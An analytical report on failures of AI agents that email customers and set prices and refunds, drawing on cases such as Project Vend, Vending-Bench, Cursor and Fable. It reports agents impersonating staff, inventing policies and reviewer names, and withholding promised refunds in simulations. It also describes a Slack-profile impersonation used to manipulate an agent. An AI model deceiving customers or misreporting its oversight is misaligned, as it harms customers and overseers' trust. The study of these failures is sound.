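Sage and Andon Labs responded to bad emails by giving their agents a new instruction. Binksmith reported on the first day that his agents were complying, but Andon Labs' café agent still impersonated a second person. Andon Labs could instead have had ordinary software fill in the sender's name. This would have prevented the agent from changing that field, but it could still have signed the message with a colleague's name.

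Andon Labs later replaced the agent's model, Google's Gemini, with OpenAI's GPT-5.5. In Nextgov's *Meet Mona, the AI Who Runs a Stockholm Coffee Shop* (2026), a barista says he believes the company wanted to compare the two models, so the change was probably not meant as a fix. Most of the menu was unavailable when Nextgov visited in June, and the article doesn't mention whether the emails to suppliers had improved.

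Willison considers the café's emails worse than the one to Pike, because suppliers had to correct the agent's mistakes and the police had to deal with its drawing. He wants operators of such experiments to keep a human in the loop for any outbound action that affects other people. Andon Labs describes the café as a controlled experiment and formally employs everyone who works there. That protects the baristas somewhat, but the suppliers and officials never agreed to take part.

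### Fable's summaries of its readers

In 2024 Fable, an app for tracking and discussing books, used a language model to write each user a short, personal summary of what they had been reading. Chris Gallello, Fable's head of product, said the model was meant to produce a "fun sentence or two" from the books' descriptions. It was also meant to tease the reader.

On 29 December 2024, Tiana Trammell had just finished three books by Black authors when she saw an AI-generated summary on the book app Fable that ended with "Don't forget to surface for the occasional white author, okay?" She shared it with her book club and on the app, where other users posted offensive summaries they had received. According to The Star's *Fable, a book app, makes changes after offensive AI messages* (2025), the model had said one person's choice of books about people with disabilities "could earn an eye-roll from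 a sloth".

Fable's head of community said two users had received unacceptable summaries. That seems low, since the article quotes three such summaries, apparently written for three different readers. The article doesn't explain how Fable counted. If the company counted complaints, it would have missed anyone who saw an offensive summary but didn't report it.

Fable already had filters for offensive language and topics, but they failed to catch the sentence that Trammell received. It was offensive because it presumed that she never reads white authors and implied that she should. It contained no slur or swear word, so a filter that looks for particular words would probably miss it. Her earlier summaries, about Christmas books, had not bothered her, so a test on those books might have found nothing wrong either.

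Futurism's *Fable Foibles* reports that Fable first responded by removing the teasing. The company then promised to label the summaries as AI-generated, let users opt out, and add a thumbs-down button for reporting problems. By early January 2025 it had decided to remove all its AI features, including the summaries. The button would have let readers report an insult only after they had read it. One user proposed that professional copywriters write a limited number of summaries and approve them in advance, which is how abandoned-cart emails used to work.

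### Apple's news alerts

Apple gave its model the narrower task of condensing iPhone notifications into a short summary. In December 2024, the model turned a BBC alert into the false report that Luigi Mangione, whom prosecutors accuse of murdering UnitedHealthcare's chief executive, had shot himself. Willison (2024) mentions another summary, "Netanyahu arrested", of a *New York Times* headline about an arrest warrant. Straight Arrow News' *Apple pulling new AI news summary feature after series of false headlines* adds that the model named a winner of the PDC World Darts Championship before anyone had won it.

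The number of people who saw these alerts is unclear. The feature was optional and worked only on the newest iPhones, and the BBC's *Apple suspends error-strewn AI generated news alerts* refers to "some readers" of the Mangione alert. Journalists and news organisations noticed the errors and publicised them. Ordinary readers had little reason to suspect a mistake, because the summary appeared beside the BBC's logo.

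Willison believes the phone itself generated each summary. If so, the BBC could not have seen the text before its readers did, and Apple may never have seen it. Willison concluded that language models should not summarise headlines without human review. But a person can't realistically review text that a phone writes from its owner's mix of alerts, so Apple had to accept some errors or turn the feature off.

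The BBC complained to Apple about its AI summaries in December. In January, Apple promised to make the role of AI clearer, which brought more criticism. It then disabled the summaries for news and entertainment apps, but kept them for other apps and displayed them in italics.

AppleInsider reported that a test version of iOS 26 brought news summaries back in the summer of 2025, with a warning in red: "Summarization may change the meaning of the original headlines." The option also told users to verify the information, but they would have to open the article to do that, so the summary would save them no time. heise online's *AI summaries reactivated* soon described new strange summaries.

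### Cursor's invented policy

Cursor is a programming tool with an AI assistant. In April 2025, the company behind it also used AI to answer support emails, with the replies signed "Sam". Some customers had found that Cursor logged them out when they switched devices. When one of them wrote to ask why, the AI replied that Cursor allowed only one device per subscription for security reasons, according to eWeek. Fortune reports that the AI called the logouts "expected behavior" under a new login policy, but no such policy existed.

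Nobody at the company read the answer before it was sent, and the invented rule was consistent with what the customer had seen. This was not a headless run, however, because the customer started the exchange.

Fortune and eWeek don't establish how many people received the answer. Users discussed it on Reddit and Hacker News, a forum popular with programmers, and some reported cancelling their subscriptions. The AI Incident Database's *Incident 1039* lists cancellations as "reportedly" a result but gives no number. Michael Truell, one of Cursor's founders, eventually acknowledged on Reddit that the response was incorrect.

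Cursor kept using automated support after the episode. In December 2025, Truell said that an AI help desk handled 80% of support tickets from the company's employees (Nolan, 2025, *Cursor developed an internal AI help desk*). Employees should be better than customers at recognising a policy that doesn't exist.

### Six kinds of error

The cases suggest six categories. They overlap, so a single message can belong to several.

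| Kind of error | Definition | Example | What a reviewer needs besides the message |
|---|---|---|---|
| False statement | The message contains something untrue | Heifer "deploying" the benefits tool; Mangione shooting himself | The facts behind each claim |
| Wrong recipient | The message goes to an address that does not belong to the intended person | AI Village's invented addresses | A reliable record of whose address it is |
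| Unwanted contact | The recipient has not agreed to hear from the sender | The thank-you email to Pike | Her consent and any earlier contact |
| Offensive tone | The wording insults or demeans the recipient | Fable's remark about white authors | Sometimes nothing, sometimes knowledge of the recipient |
| Excessive volume | The recipient gets too many messages, even if each is acceptable alone | The café's "EMERGENCY" emails | Every other message to the same person |
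| Unauthorised commitment | The message promises or imposes terms that the company has not approved | Cursor's limit of one device | The company's actual policies |

The public cases contain only a mild version of the wrong-recipient error. Most of AI Village's invented addresses reached nobody, whereas the shop's faulty join would send one customer details of another's purchases. Cursor's device limit is an unusual example of an unauthorised commitment because it took something away from customers. A company has more to lose when an agent promises them something. According to Brooks, an earlier Andon Labs vending-machine agent offered customers refunds and never paid them.

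Some of the false statements concerned the sender. Cursor's bot had a human name, the café's agent used employees' names, and Apple's summaries appeared under the BBC's logo. AI Village's emails disclosed that an AI had written them, but they carried the name "Claude Opus 4.5", and Willison saw comments from people who blamed Anthropic, which had nothing to do with the experiment. A reviewer who reads only the body of a message can miss these errors.

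The hypothetical shop's error rate depends on what it counts as an error. If its 500 wrong messages a week include only false statements, that total leaves out an accurate reminder sent to someone who has opted out of marketing, or a third reminder in two days about the same pair of boots.

None of the experiments was an ordinary marketing deployment. To see what would happen, Sage and Andon Labs gave their agents broad goals and considerable freedom, while a shop's agent usually performs one narrow task thousands of times. Fable, Apple and Cursor ran real products, but their systems wrote summaries and support replies rather than offers.

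Public cases are also a biased sample of the errors that reach people. Pike and the BBC have large audiences, Cursor's customers include many people who post on programming forums, and Trammell's summary was shocking enough to share. Willison could reconstruct the email to Pike only because Sage publishes its agents' logs. A shopper who receives an email with the wrong price for a pair of boots will probably just delete it. In Sinch's survey, the most common reason for withdrawing a customer communications agent was the exposure of personal data, but none of these public cases involved that. This could be chance, given so few cases, but companies also have little reason to publicise a leak that outsiders haven't noticed.

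## What goes wrong when an agent sets prices, discounts and refunds?

An agent that can change prices or grant refunds can lose a company money even if everything it writes is true. The most detailed account of such losses comes from Project Vend, in which Anthropic and its partner Andon Labs let Anthropic's models run a small shop in 2025.

### The office shop

The shop, in Anthropic's San Francisco office, was a small refrigerator, some baskets and an iPad for self-checkout. An agent nicknamed Claudius, which ran on Claude Sonnet 3.7, managed the shop. It chose the stock, set the prices and decided when to reorder. It could search the web, keep notes, change prices at the checkout and talk to customers, who were Anthropic employees, on the workplace chat service Slack. Andon Labs employees restocked the shelves and acted as the wholesaler, though the agent wasn't told this. Its email tool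 couldn't reach anyone outside the experiment.

Anthropic reports that the agent quoted prices for tungsten cubes without finding out what they cost. The shop's value fell most steeply when the agent bought many metal cubes and priced them below what it had paid. Employees also talked it into issuing discount codes, and other employees then used those discounts to lower prices it had already quoted. It gave some goods away, including a bag of crisps and a tungsten cube.

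The agent also missed profits. A customer offered $100 for a six-pack of Irn-Bru, a Scottish soft drink that costs $15 online, but the agent only said it would keep the request in mind. Missed sales like this don't appear in a shop's accounts.

The agent also offered a 25% discount to Anthropic employees. One of them pointed out that employees made up 99% of its customers, so the offer amounted to a price cut of almost a quarter for the whole shop. The agent called this an excellent point and, after more discussion, announced that it would abolish discount codes. Nobody had removed its ability to grant discounts, though, and within days it was offering them again.

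Andon Labs' *Safety Report August 2025* (2025) describes similar behaviour at seven vending machines in the offices of AI companies and related firms. The machines had more than 500 users and over $14,000 in sales. Andon Labs had tried six language models, but no agent had made a meaningful profit. Some agents gave discounts after being explicitly told not to. The seven machines probably include Anthropic's, in which case the two accounts overlap.

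One of these agents announced a "Happy Hour" in which everything cost $1, including special orders, and agreed to sell a customer a Tesla Cybertruck at that price. It also sold $50 store credits for $1 each. Another customer asked for 1,000 of them. The agent first calculated this as $1,000 of credit for $1,000, but agreed to $50,000 of credit after the customer corrected it. It then let him pay the $1,000 out of the new credit.

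Andon Labs puts the direct loss at $49,000, but this was only a loss on paper because the agent ended up cancelling the orders. It did so after someone asked whether the Happy Hour was financially viable and it wrote to Andon Labs for guidance. The case still shows that a discount can be given as credit. Paying $1 for $50 of credit is the same as getting 98% off, but a rule that only compared each item's price with its normal price would not have flagged anything the customer bought with that credit.

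### A second agent to approve discounts

Anthropic's *Project Vend* (18 December 2025) describes the second phase, which used the newer models Claude Sonnet 4 and later Sonnet 4.5. The business added a second machine in San Francisco and others in New York and London. Anthropic gave the agent a database of customers and orders, a web browser for comparing suppliers, and an inventory that always showed what each item had cost. The agent could also create payment links to collect the money before ordering the goods.

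Anthropic added two more agents. Clothius designed and sold branded merchandise, and Seymour Cash was the chief executive, added partly to stop the indiscriminate discounts and giveaways of the first phase. Seymour Cash set targets for Claudius, such as selling 100 items in a week, and the two discussed strategy in their own Slack channel. In one message, it wrote that all financial decisions needed its approval and that no price should leave a margin below 50%.

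People still did much of the work. The agents had no access to a payment interface, so a person checked every purchase. People also delivered the goods, stacked the shelves and helped the agents out of awkward situations with customers. According to Andon Labs, its staff processed refunds by hand, at least in August 2025. Once, when the staff took more than half an hour to respond, the chief executive agent produced a long series of meaningless notes and tasks about a payment "apocalypse".

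After the chief executive arrived, there were about 80% fewer discounts and half as many free items, but three times as many refunds and twice as many store credits. The chief executive refused more than 100 requests from Claudius to treat a customer leniently, but it approved about eight times as many, or roughly 89% of the requests.

A company that tracked only discounts would have considered the new arrangement a great success. Having people pay out the refunds by hand doesn't seem to have kept refunds down either. A person who pays out a refund that an agent has already approved can stop it, but only if their job includes checking whether it should be paid.

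### How the loss moved

Anthropic notes that a discount reduces or eliminates the profit margin on an item, while a refund or store credit gives up all the revenue. On the £60 boots, the 10% discount costs the hypothetical shop £6. If the shop refunds a customer in full and lets her keep the boots, it loses £60, as much as it saves by refusing ten such discounts. A £60 credit costs the same if she spends it on something she would have bought anyway. Otherwise, it costs only what the shop paid for the goods, which is £30 at the same margin.

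The overall effect of the chief executive therefore depends on how much the shop was losing in each way beforehand. Let D, G, R and C be the amounts that it lost each week to discounts, giveaways, refunds and credits. If the average size of each stayed the same, the weekly loss went from

D + G + R + C to 0.2D + 0.5G + 3R + 2C.

If discounts fall by 80% and giveaways by half, but refunds triple and credits double, the total loss rises whenever the added refunds and credits exceed the savings. For example, a shop that had been losing £1,000 to discounts, £200 to giveaways and £300 each to refunds and credits would save £900 on discounts and giveaways but lose another £900 on refunds and credits, leaving its total loss unchanged.

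Anthropic published changes in the number of concessions but not the amounts, so outsiders can't work out which side of that line the real shop was on. Some refunds were presumably justified, since a customer whose order never arrives should get her money back. The shop was also expanding, and more sales would have led to more refunds under any manager. Anthropic doesn't credit the chief executive with the improvement in profits, and suggests that the business may have started to make money in spite of the chief executive.

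The shift probably happened because the new rule made discounts harder to give but didn't change the agent's tendency to give customers something. A customer who was refused a discount was still in the chat and still dissatisfied. A credit would satisfy her just as well, and a chief executive watching for discounts would be less likely to object to it.

The same thing could happen at the hypothetical shop without any chat. Suppose the shop caps every discount at 10% with a *hard limit*, a rule in ordinary code that the model cannot override. The agent's goal is to recover baskets, and it can also offer free delivery and store credit. It sends the boots customer a code for £6 off, which is within the limit, and adds a £10 credit for her next order. If it does this in 1,000 of its 20,000 weekly discount messages, it gives away £10,000 of credit a week, none of which would appear in a report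 on discounts. To prevent this, the limit would have to apply to the combined value of everything the customer receives, including on her previous orders, or the agent could spread the same value over several messages.

### One copy of a model supervising another

Anthropic says the chief executive was lenient because it ran on the same underlying model as Claudius and had many of the same weaknesses. When an employee proposed a contract to buy a large quantity of onions in January at a price fixed in advance, neither agent objected. The chief executive called the idea brilliant and drew up terms for 400 pounds. Another employee then told them about the Onion Futures Act, a 1958 American law that bans such contracts, and the chief executive cancelled the plan.

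A second copy of a model has no knowledge that the first lacks. It may catch the first copy's random mistakes, but if both have learned to please whoever is asking, the second will tend to approve what the first proposes. The chief executive agent, which was responsible for every financial decision, also made mistakes of its own. In one pep talk, it gave a revenue target of $15,000, a current total of $2,649.20 and a remaining gap of $12,287.25. The gap should have been $12,350.80, though the error of about $64 did no harm in that message.

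Anthropic's explanation is plausible, but it didn't run the obvious test of putting a different company's model in charge to see whether the approval rate fell. An approval rate of 89% doesn't prove that the reviewer was bad, because most of the requests might have been reasonable. The targets may also have raised the approval rate, since a manager that has to make 100 sales a week has a reason to approve discounts.

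Some evidence suggests that a different model would not have helped much. Andon Labs, which had used six models by August 2025, described all of its agents as very sycophantic and blamed this on training models to be helpful chatbots. If most companies train their models this way, a reviewer model from another company could have the same bias (see the section on automated checks).

A customer can't rely on the agent to tell her whether anyone reviewed her price. When an Andon Labs employee asked one agent who made sure its prices were fair, it described a pricing and finance team that included a compliance officer, and claimed that at least two team members reviewed every price change. When asked for names, it gave four, but none of these people existed. Andon Labs published the agent's reasoning, in which it considered whether it could give real names, found that it had none, and made some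 up.

### What made the shop profitable

The Decoder's *Anthropic's AI store makes money while debating eternal transcendence* describes Anthropic's chart of weekly results, which shows large losses in April and May 2025 and steady profits from October onwards. Anthropic says that requiring the store's agent, Claudius, to follow set procedures was one of the changes that mattered most. In the first phase, Claudius responded to requests for new products immediately, with a low price and an optimistic delivery date. In the second, it was instructed to check both with its research tools before replying. Prices rose and delivery times lengthened, but both became more realistic.

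The cost data worked in a similar way. An agent that doesn't know a cube cost $50 can't tell that $40 is a bad price. When the purchase price is always shown, the agent would have to ignore it to sell at a loss, whereas before it only had to fail to look it up. Both changes gave the agent facts it needed before it made an offer, without relying on a second agent's opinion.

Even with costs visible, the shop still sold some items at a loss. The Decoder reports that hats with the shop's name on them sold at a loss of about 50%, while the popular stress balls made a profit of more than 40%. Anthropic isn't sure why the hats were so cheap. It is also unclear whether the chief executive's rule about 50% margins applied to the hats when the merchandise agent priced them. If it did, it was an instruction in a message, which an agent can overlook. Checkout code that rejected any price below cost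 would have blocked these sales whether or not the agent followed the rule.

It is hard to say how much any single change contributed, because Anthropic adjusted the system throughout, without a clear boundary between the two phases, and better models, new tools, new instructions and new locations all came within a few months. Anthropic credits better instructions with reducing unwise discounts. Andon Labs also made it easier to profit from certain tungsten cubes by buying a laser engraver and putting logos on them itself.

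At least part of the improvement in Anthropic's offices may have come from customers who had stopped pressing the agent for deals. Anthropic acknowledges that its employees had begun to tire of doing so, and it handed the shop over to reporters at the *Wall Street Journal* to find people who hadn't. The reporters tested the arrangements from both phases. Futurism's *AIs Controlling Vending Machines Start Cartel After Being Told to Maximize Profits* describes a kiosk in the newsroom with a starting balance of $1,000 and a second agent as chief executive. The agent ordered a PlayStation 5, several bottles of wine and a live fish, and ended in financial ruin.

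### Bargaining by chat

Nearly all of these customers could argue with the agent, and many did so for fun. Andon Labs counted several attempts a day at each location to manipulate its agents. In one case, people copied an Andon Labs employee's Slack profile and persuaded an agent to agree to sell MacBooks for $5 each. No order went through, because a person had to complete each purchase.

A headless customer agent doesn't face this pressure, because the shopper who left the boots in her basket can't ask for 25% and then hold out for more. The discounts that people talked Claudius into, and its total loss, are therefore a poor guide to what a headless agent would give away. Claudius's other mistakes are more relevant, because an agent could make them without anyone arguing with it. Claudius set prices without checking costs, went back to a practice it had just abandoned, and turned to credits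 and refunds when discounts became harder to grant.

Shoppers can also get discounts from a background agent without messaging it. If the shop regularly sends 10% off to people who abandon their baskets, some will learn to do so on purpose. The agent would receive the same data from them as from shoppers who had lost interest, so it would count their purchases as recovered sales and its recovery rate would be misleadingly high.

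Hindustan Times' *Internet mocks business owner for using AI after chatbot gives 80% discount* reports a Reddit post by a man in Britain who said he ran a small business with an AI chat assistant. By his account, a customer talked the assistant into a 25% discount, bargained it up to 80% and placed an order for more than £8,000, all without his authorisation. He wrote that he would lose thousands of pounds on materials alone, and that when he tried to cancel, the customer threatened to take him to the small claims court and gave him three days to respond.

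Nobody appears to have verified the story, and the report doesn't name the owner or the shop. It also doesn't specify whether £8,000 was the price before or after the discount. If it was before, the customer expected to pay about £1,600, and if it was after, the goods would normally have cost £40,000. A later section covers whether the customer could legally hold the owner to the offer.

If the account is accurate, the owner had two advantages over a company with a background agent, because the order was large enough to stand out and he could see how the discount had grown in stages during a conversation. Suppose the hypothetical shop's agent issues an 80% code for the boots because it misread a field in the customer's data. The boots sell for £12 and the shop, which paid £30 for them, loses £18. There is no conversation to read, the customer has done nothing suspicious, and the code is one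 of 20,000 that week. A maximum discount in the software that creates the codes would stop either mistake.

### Refunds that the agent promised and didn't pay

In Vending-Bench, a simulation Andon Labs built to test models, some agents have made the opposite mistake and kept money they owed to customers. *Vending-Bench 2* gives a model $500 and a vending machine to run for one simulated year. The model has to find suppliers, order stock by email, set prices, and cope with late deliveries and dishonest sellers. Dissatisfied customers can write at any time to demand a refund. According to the instructions, only the bank balance at the end of the year counts. The unpaid refunds that Brooks mentions come from this simulation, so no real customers lost money.

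Claude World's *Opus 4.6 on Vending-Bench* (2026), an unofficial summary of Andon Labs' findings, describes how Claude Opus 4.6 handled a complaint about an expired Snickers bar from a simulated customer called Bonnie. The agent promised her $3.50, then decided not to send it because every dollar counted. In its review of the year, it listed "Refund Avoidance" among its successful strategies and put the savings at hundreds of dollars. It finished with an average of about $8,018, a record at the time. The business magazine Inc. also reports the $3.50 offer, but it too relies on Andon Labs.

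An employee who checked the message to Bonnie before it went out would have approved it, because it was courteous and gave her what she wanted. The error was that the payment never took place. A shop can catch this by checking that every refund promised in its messages has a matching payment in its accounts. Better still, its software can make the payment first and only then let the agent write to the customer.

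Newer models have not improved steadily. Andon Labs' *Opus 4.8 on Vending-Bench* (May 2026) reports finding no deception of this kind by Opus 4.8, which also earned less than its predecessors. The problem returned with Opus 5. TechRepublic's *Claude Opus 5 Vending Test Shows Profit-Driven AI Risks* (2026) reports that it paid customers a total of $8.54 in refunds over six runs of the competitive version of the test, in which several models operate machines at the same location. In one run, it reasoned that ignoring refund requests would save money and carried no clear penalty. OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol paid out $655, about $109 a run, and still won, so honouring refunds was affordable.

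The latest results, from 24 September 2026, are in Andon Labs' *Opus 5.5, GPT-6 Sol and Grok 4.7 on Vending-Bench*. Playing alone, GPT-6 Sol averaged $14,428, Grok 4.7 $10,537 and Claude Opus 5.5 $9,235. All three deceived suppliers, and GPT-6 Sol kept goods it hadn't paid for. GPT-6 Astra has the highest average so far, about $15,515.

These results come from a simulation game, and the models may have treated it as one. Claude World notes that Opus 4.6 referred to "in-game time" in its plans. The competitive version had a channel for reporting problems to management, but TechRepublic reports that every message received the same automatic reply and nobody intervened. A real shop would have customers who complained again or asked their banks to reverse the charge. The simulation shows that a model may withhold refunds when its instructions reward only the final balance, but it can't establish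 how often a real shop's agent would do so.

A company would probably notice unpaid refunds more slowly than excessive discounts. The money Claudius gave away made the office shop's results worse, which gave Anthropic a reason to investigate, but unpaid refunds make results look better. If the hypothetical shop's agent promised 200 customers £5 each for late deliveries and paid none of them, the shop would be £1,000 better off that week, and the only people with a reason to object would be customers who had each lost £5.

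## How often do agents err, and how long does it go unnoticed?

Researchers usually measure agents' error rates using a *benchmark*, a fixed set of tasks with known correct results. On the 2026 benchmarks closest to the work of a headless customer agent, even the best models get roughly 10% to 30% of the work wrong or leave it undone. Most of the tasks are harder than writing a reminder about a pair of boots, so these figures don't predict the hypothetical shop's error rate. They are more useful as evidence of which mistakes are common and how easily a failure can look like a success.

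### Tests with shop policies and customer records

*τ-bench* (2024) introduced a widely used benchmark that covers an online shop and an airline. A language model plays a customer who wants, for example, to return an item. The agent talks with this customer, must follow a written policy, and uses tools that read or change the order database. At the end, software compares the database with how it would look after a correct run.

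*J-tau* (Yano, Hirako and colleagues, 2026) presents a Japanese version of the benchmark and rescores 11 models on the English original. The six strongest solved between 81% and 89% of the 114 English shop tasks, averaged over three attempts. LLM Stats' *Tau2 Retail* lists a higher score of 91.9% for Claude Opus 4.6, but LLM Stats has verified none of the listed results.

Simulated customers cause some of the failures on such a test, so an 11% failure rate can overstate how often the agent was wrong. In the Japanese version, GLM-5.2 failed 63 of 342 attempts at shop tasks. Yano and colleagues had another model assign blame, and it attributed 23 of the failures to the agent (6.7% of all attempts) and 36 to the simulated customer, for instance for departing from its instructions. Simulated customers seem to behave worse in Japanese than in English, so the split may be different in the English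 original.

Some tasks also had no single right answer. In one type, the customer didn't specify which of several cards to use, so the agent had to guess the card in the answer key. Yano and colleagues found that about 10% of the original shop and airline tasks were invalid. A Princeton page about the first release, *Benchmark*, reports known faults in 24 of the 50 airline tasks.

Other flaws make agents look better than they are. The benchmark's software treated empty replies as technical faults and left cases where they persisted out of the score. The small model Qwen3.5-4B scored 93.3% on airline tasks under that rule, but 28.7% when Yano and colleagues counted its empty replies as failures. At the hypothetical shop, a shopper would get either no message or a standard one when the agent's reply was empty.

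A correct database doesn't prove that the agent followed the policy either. *τ-bench* gives the example of an agent that processes a return without first asking the customer to confirm it. *When Evaluators of AI Agents Disagree* (Im, 2026) cites work by Rabinovich and colleagues on the airline tasks, in which 8% to 17% of data-changing actions broke the policy even though the final state was right.

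Tests on customer records are more recent. In *CRMArena-Pro* (2025), the leading agents completed about 58% of tasks that took a single exchange and 35% of those that took several. Newer models have since replaced the ones tested. The newer *CRM-Agent-Bench* (Banerjee, Lan and Cao, 2026), also from Salesforce, has 555 tasks in nine business areas. Software checks the agent's actions, their details and order, and the final records, while a language model judges the replies. Some tasks also specify things the agent must not do. An agent passes a task only if it passes every check that applies.

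The 16 systems passed between 64.3% and 83.6% of the tasks, and Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash scored highest. They did worst in customer support, where they averaged 56%. In marketing, the closest area to abandoned-basket emails, they scored between 62% and 100%. There were only 21 marketing tasks, though, so one mistake changed a score by almost five points.

Scores fall much further when the rules are spread over many documents. In *τ-Knowledge*, Shi, Zytek and colleagues (2026) gave agents about 700 documents on a bank's products and procedures, and the best agents succeeded on about 25.5% of first attempts. Current models may do better than this March 2026 result, but a shop that keeps its discount rules in many old memos should expect more errors than one that keeps them on a single page.

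Error rates can differ greatly even between fairly similar kinds of customer service. Im ran two older models, GPT-4.1 and GPT-4.1 mini, on shop and airline tasks and counted how often they changed data when they should have changed nothing. Without safeguards, this happened in 0.8% of shop runs and 19.3% of airline runs, probably because the airline tasks gave the agents more requests to refuse. A shop therefore can't assume that an agent with a good record on reminders will do equally well on refunds.

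### A test in which nobody asks

In all these tests, a customer starts the conversation and can answer questions. *AutoBuddy* (Chen, Madrigal Diaz and colleagues, 2026), a Microsoft study, tested agents that start work without a request. The agent reads a simulated employee's emails, chats, calendar and files, identifies outstanding tasks and carries them out. It is allowed to send messages and change records without approval.

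Chen and colleagues tested 17 models on the same 120 tasks, three times each. Some tasks allowed partial credit. Claude Opus 5.5 had the highest average, 0.70 out of 1, and Claude Haiku 4.5 had the lowest, 0.23. Across all models, agents attempted 4,943 tasks that they had correctly identified. The right-hand column below gives a rough equivalent for each outcome at the hypothetical shop.

| Outcome | Share of attempts | Equivalent at the shop |
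|---|---|---|
| Fully correct | 49.8% | The right customer gets an accurate email |
| The agent stopped to ask, or reported that it was blocked | 17.9% | The email waits for an answer from somebody at the shop |
| Right target, wrong or incomplete content | 15.0% | The email gives the wrong price |
| Wrong record, audience or channel | 10.2% | Another customer gets the email |
| The agent reported success but had made no change that counted | 5.3% | The log shows a discount code that doesn't exist |
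| Wrong format, or a misjudgement of whether the question had an answer | 1.9% | The email is unreadable, or promises something the data can't support |

These shares include weak models that few companies would choose for this work. They also count stopping to ask as a failure, though a shop might well prefer a needless question to a wrong email. GPT-6.1 Sol stopped to ask in 41% of its attempts and Opus 5.5 in 7%. In a background system where no one is assigned to answer, GPT-6.1 Sol would leave many customers without a message.

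The wrong-target errors are more worrying for a company that sends messages. They occurred in 20.7% of attempts at tasks that involved writing to colleagues or sharing documents. Some were mild, such as a report sent by chat instead of the requested email, but others left out people who should have received a document.

Agents also listed work that didn't need doing. Of 1,663 such false alarms, 60% were requests that somebody had already answered, much like reminding a shopper about boots she has already bought. Grok 4.7 treated 88% of the finished items on its lists as unfinished, compared with 9% for GPT-5.6 Sol. Chen and colleagues let the agents carry out only the tasks that matched a real one, so Grok's false alarms didn't lower its overall score, but at a shop they would have gone out as emails.

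The 0.5% error rate assumed for the hypothetical shop is about a twentieth of the lowest failure rate in the rescored shop test. That could be realistic for an agent that writes four sentences from clean data, but these benchmarks don't confirm it. A shop can only find out its own rate by checking its messages.

### Succeeding once and succeeding every time

If attempts are independent, an agent that succeeds in 90% of them will succeed in eight out of eight only 43% of the time (0.9⁸ ≈ 0.43). *τ-bench* measures this kind of consistency with pass^k, the probability that an agent completes the same task in all of *k* attempts, averaged over the tasks.

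In practice, repeated attempts at the same task are not independent. Banerjee and colleagues ran every system three times, and Gemini 3.8 Flash succeeded in 85.5% of its attempts on average. If every task had been equally hard and every attempt independent, it would have completed about 347 of the 555 tasks all three times. It actually did so for 434, or 78.2%. All of its roughly 241 failures were on the other 121 tasks, which it failed about two times out of three on average.

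This suggests that the hypothetical shop's 500 wrong messages a week would be concentrated among some customers. If they were spread at random, a customer who received one message a week would have a 23% chance of getting at least one wrong message in a year. If the agent instead has trouble with certain baskets, such as those containing a gift card, most customers would never see an error, while those who often buy gift cards would see several. Running the agent again on the same basket would often produce the same mistake.

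Chance still plays some part. Gemini completed 480 tasks in both the second and third rounds, but 15 new failures had replaced 15 old ones. A company that compared only the totals would miss this change. An update to the model or its instructions could also leave the total the same while different customers get the wrong messages.

### How long before somebody complains?

Without human review, the first sign of an error is often a complaint. Suppose one in 50 customers who receive a wrong message reports it. This is also an assumption, and the real share must vary with the mistake. On average, 50 people will have received a wrong message by the time of the first report, including the person who reports it. Half the time the number will be 35 or fewer, but about one time in 20 it will be around 150 or more.

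If *n* customers a week are affected and each reports the fault with probability *r*, the average wait for the first report is

1 / (*n* × *r*) weeks.

With 500 wrong messages a week and a reporting rate of 1 in 50, the average wait for the first report is a tenth of a week, or about 17 hours. However, the 500 messages are unlikely to have a single cause. If ten faults each affect 50 customers a week, the average wait for the first report of a given fault is a week. For a fault that affects only five customers a week, such as a wrong product name in baskets with one rare brand, the average wait is ten weeks. In both cases, about 50 customers have received the error by the time of the first report.

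One complaint rarely prompts an investigation, however, because an employee who reads that an email had the wrong price will probably apologise, correct it and move on. If the shop investigates only after three similar complaints, the average number of people affected rises to 150, and the rare fault lasts for 30 weeks. Even then, somebody has to notice that the three complaints, which different employees may have answered, are about the same fault.

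Complaints also greatly understate the error rate. The shop would receive about ten a week, or one for every 10,000 messages, so a manager who relied on them would estimate the error rate at 0.01%, when the assumed rate is 0.5%.

### Errors that nobody reports

A *silent error* is one that neither the customer nor the system reports. For such an error *r* is zero, so the formula gives no finite wait, however many messages the shop sends. A shopper who was about to buy boots at full price has no reason to complain if she receives a code for 10% off, or even 80% off. Someone who should have received an email and didn't can't know that anything is missing. A shopper who reads that only two pairs are left, when there are 200, may buy the boots at once and never learn that the message was wrong.

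Complaints are skewed towards errors that annoy customers, and they reveal very little about errors that cost the shop money. An agent trained to reduce complaints may just give away more in discounts.

Such errors often go unreported because the agent's replies show no sign of them. In one run that Banerjee and colleagues describe, the agent put through a $15.50 purchase twice. Its reply to the customer, its actions and their order all passed the checks. The error showed only in the final records, where the customer had 310 loyalty points instead of 155. For the four systems they examined in this way, judging the replies alone would have raised the success rate by 10.5 to 11 percentage points, so about one task in ten had an acceptable reply but a failure somewhere else.

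Im found the same problem in transcripts that included the agent's tool calls. In 1,007 of 2,160 runs, the database did not match the correct one, but a language model that read the transcripts passed 929 of those runs. The model was small and older, but a customer who receives an email has even less information, because she sees only the final text.

### A bad night

One change to the agent's instructions, data or model can spoil every message at once, because all the messages depend on them. The calculations so far leave this out, since they assume that errors arrive at a steady rate. Suppose an employee edits the instructions at ten in the evening and mistakenly adds a line about free returns, which the shop doesn't offer. Every email from then on promises them. At an even rate of about 595 messages an hour, the agent sends roughly 4,800 of these emails before the office opens at six,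 which is more wrong messages than it would normally send in nine weeks.

The agent sends the first 50 emails within about five minutes, but most recipients are asleep and nobody is answering the support line. By the time employees arrive, the shop has made the same promise 4,800 times, and about 95 people have complained or will soon. The cause is easier to find than that of a rare fault because these customers are all asking about the same promise.

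If the shop had one such night every ten weeks and made no other mistakes, its average error rate would be 0.48%. A shop that gets 500 messages wrong every week has almost the same rate, 0.5%, but needs a different remedy. Checking messages in any of the nine good weeks would have found no errors. A benchmark would also have missed the problem, because it tests one fixed version of the agent before the bad edit.

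### Robodebt and MiDAS

Governments sent automated accusations to the public long before companies had language models to write emails. Two well-documented cases, in Australia and Michigan, show how long a faulty system can keep running even when many recipients object.

Robodebt was an Australian scheme to recover overpaid welfare benefits. According to APRA's *Robodebt Royal Commission* (2024), a financial regulator's summary of the official inquiry, the scheme relied heavily on income averaging, which spreads a person's income evenly over a longer period. Someone who earned A$24,000 in the first half of a year and nothing in the second would appear to have earned A$2,000 every month. If she had correctly claimed benefits while out of work, the calculation could show that she had been overpaid. Catherine Holmes, who led the inquiry, called averaging without other evidence "patently unreliable"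 in her preface, which Tasmanian Times' *Report* (2023) reproduces.

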